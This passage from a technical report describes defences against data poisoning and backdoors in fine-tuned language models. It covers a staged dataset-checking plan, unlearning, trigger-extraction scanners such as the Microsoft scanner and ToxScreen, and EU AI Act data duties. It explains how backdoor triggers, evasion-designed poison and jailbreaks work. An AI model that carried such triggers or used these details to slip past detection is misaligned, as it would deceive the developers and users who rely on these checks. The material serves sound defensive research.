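Quarantining a source means setting its data aside without deleting it, so the team can investigate. If the customer-service company quarantined all its customer submissions, it would lose 15% of its dataset, including every question in customers' own words. With good provenance records, it could quarantine only the suspicious accounts, but the attacker may have opened others.

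A team that finds poison after training can try to make the model unlearn it. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested this on models that summarise documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They fine-tuned a model on the suspect data, then used influence functions to find the examples that most affected its results on 1,000 clean documents. They checked those examples for signs of poisoning, such as reversed sentiment or altered facts, and adjusted the model to make the suspicious summaries less likely.

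Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. Unlearning restored an average of 85.3% of the model's original behaviour and was four to six times more efficient than full retraining. The figure fell to 78–82% when the attacker designed the poison to evade the defence. Poison made up at least 2.5% of the data, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a few hundred poisoned examples in a large dataset. For a small fine-tuning run, retraining on cleaned data is probably better because unlearning only partly repairs the model.

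### An order of checks for 50,000 examples

Running quick checks first avoids spending days on a dataset that the team will reject because of a bad hash. The table gives a possible order of checks for a fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 questions and answers from three sources. The times are rough estimates, and "stop" means that nobody starts the main training run until the team has explained or fixed the problem.

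| Step | Check | Effort | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify hashes and signatures, and list who supplied what | An hour or two | A file fails its hash, or nobody can identify a source |
| 2 | Search for duplicates and overlap with the evaluation set | An hour or two | Test questions appear in the training data, or one account submitted the same text many times |
| 3 | Compare word frequencies between sources | An hour or two | An unexplained phrase is common in one source and goes with one kind of answer |
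| 4 | Compute persona-vector scores | Half a day | One source scores far above the trusted examples for a harmful trait |
| 5 | Read 300 random examples from each source | Two days | A reader confirms a planted example, or there are more errors than the team allows |
| 6 | Run a language-model judge, with seeded tests | Several days | Reviewers confirm a planted example, or recall is too low for a clean result to mean anything |
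| 7 | Fine-tune a proxy on the full mixture and another on trusted data, several times each | About a week | The difference exceeds the limit in the specification |
| 8 | Run stress tests, or certify important predictions by voting | Weeks | A change within the poison budget causes the stated failure, or the certificate is smaller than the budget |

At the speed Kowal and colleagues reported, scoring 50,000 examples with persona vectors would take about two hours of computing. Influence functions would take about 16 hours, so it makes sense to save them for finding the cause after a trial run fails.

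If the team reads 300 examples from one source and finds no bad ones, the rate of bad examples there could still be as high as about 1%. For a source that supplied 10,000 examples, that would be 100 bad ones, so the team should read more if its poison budget is below 100. Step 8 is worth the time mainly when a wrong prediction could do serious harm. If the team adds or removes a source, it should repeat step 7.

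### Scanning the trained model

Testing the dataset can't show exactly what the finished model has learned. A proxy model may behave differently from the intended one, and a team that fine-tunes someone else's model could inherit a backdoor that was never in its own data. Some checks therefore have to wait until after training.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It needs access to the model's parameters, but not to the training data, and the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison:

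1. Give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that occur repeatedly in these outputs.
3. Place short pieces of those strings before ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from its usual one.
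4. Take the ten most suspicious strings and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after a trigger. In the other five, the trigger either was not among the repeated strings or did not reach the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger.

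The detector flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. If one model in 1,000 in a public collection had a backdoor, even a 1% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for each backdoor found.

The last step also requires choosing which change in behaviour to measure. For the fixed sentence, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were, and for the code they used a security analysis program. Neither measure is likely to detect answers that subtly favour one company's products. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

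Triggers based on meaning may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that the scanner's first step could fail on such triggers, although the full scanner was not tested. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internal activations. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

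### What ToxScreen finds and misses

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) also assume that the tester knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. They created about 800 backdoored models from six existing models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The most successful way to find the trigger was a simple search that adds each of about 24,000 tokens to around 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour.

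The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the other backdoors barely worked, so missing them matters less. But the test was easier than real testing, where the tester wouldn't know the trigger or its position. The researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the attacker had put the trigger. More complex methods, which use gradients to construct a prompt, never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

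Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the simple search. In one model, half of the unplanted tokens each made it answer at least 53% of harmful requests. In another model, which classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the trigger's ranking first was not informative.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

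where c is the candidate. For a backdoor that stops refusals, σ₁ measures how strongly changes to the input affect the way the model's parameters control refusal. A planted trigger bypasses that control, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so a tester should calibrate it on models with known backdoors.

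The search can't find a trigger that isn't a token. In one set of models, the trigger was any discussion of a particular person, which made the model write negatively about that person. To find this trigger, a tester would have to suspect that person first. A backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden was easier to find by accident, because "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97% of the time.

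Hughes and colleagues assume the tester has no clean model for comparison, but a team that has tested its own dataset can often train one. The customer-service company could fine-tune the same base model on only its staff examples and run the search on both versions. A phrase that produces harmful answers only in the version trained on the full dataset would be much stronger evidence than a high rank in one model. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the base model, because both versions would inherit it.

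Comparing with a clean version can also reveal side effects. Installing a backdoor changed TruthfulQA scores by up to 10%, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. Harmless differences in the training data might also shift TruthfulQA scores, so a change in score is only a reason to investigate.

When a model comes without its training data, Thota and Nilizadeh propose measuring how much small changes to a document alter the model's summary. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones, and in their main tests the method identified every poisoned model with no false alarms. The method requires neither the trigger nor access to the model's parameters, but it was designed and tested only for summarisation.

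### Legal requirements and standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as software that assesses loan applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, and must be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". Developers must also have suitable procedures for matters such as the data's origin, labelling, cleaning and possible biases. The Commission's summary on the same page leaves out "to the best extent possible", but it is not legally binding.

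According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of existing models used in training. Neither article specifies a sample size, a minimum recall or a maximum error rate. The seeded tests and sampling limits described above are therefore possible evidence of compliance, but the articles don't specifically require them.

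As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

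The same regulation lets some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying conditions in a separate EU law on the security of digital products. It also allows developers, subject to safeguards, to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Such data could help a tester check whether a filter removes too many examples from one ethnic group.

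Some duties already apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2025 as the start of these duties and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. According to the copy of Annex XI at artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must document how they obtained, selected and filtered the training data, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. This requirement sets no standard for how well their checks must work.

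NIST describes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the source of this report's attack types, as voluntary guidance on identifying and managing attacks, with a standard terminology. A team can use its terms in contracts and test specifications so that the team and its suppliers mean the same thing by "clean-label poisoning".
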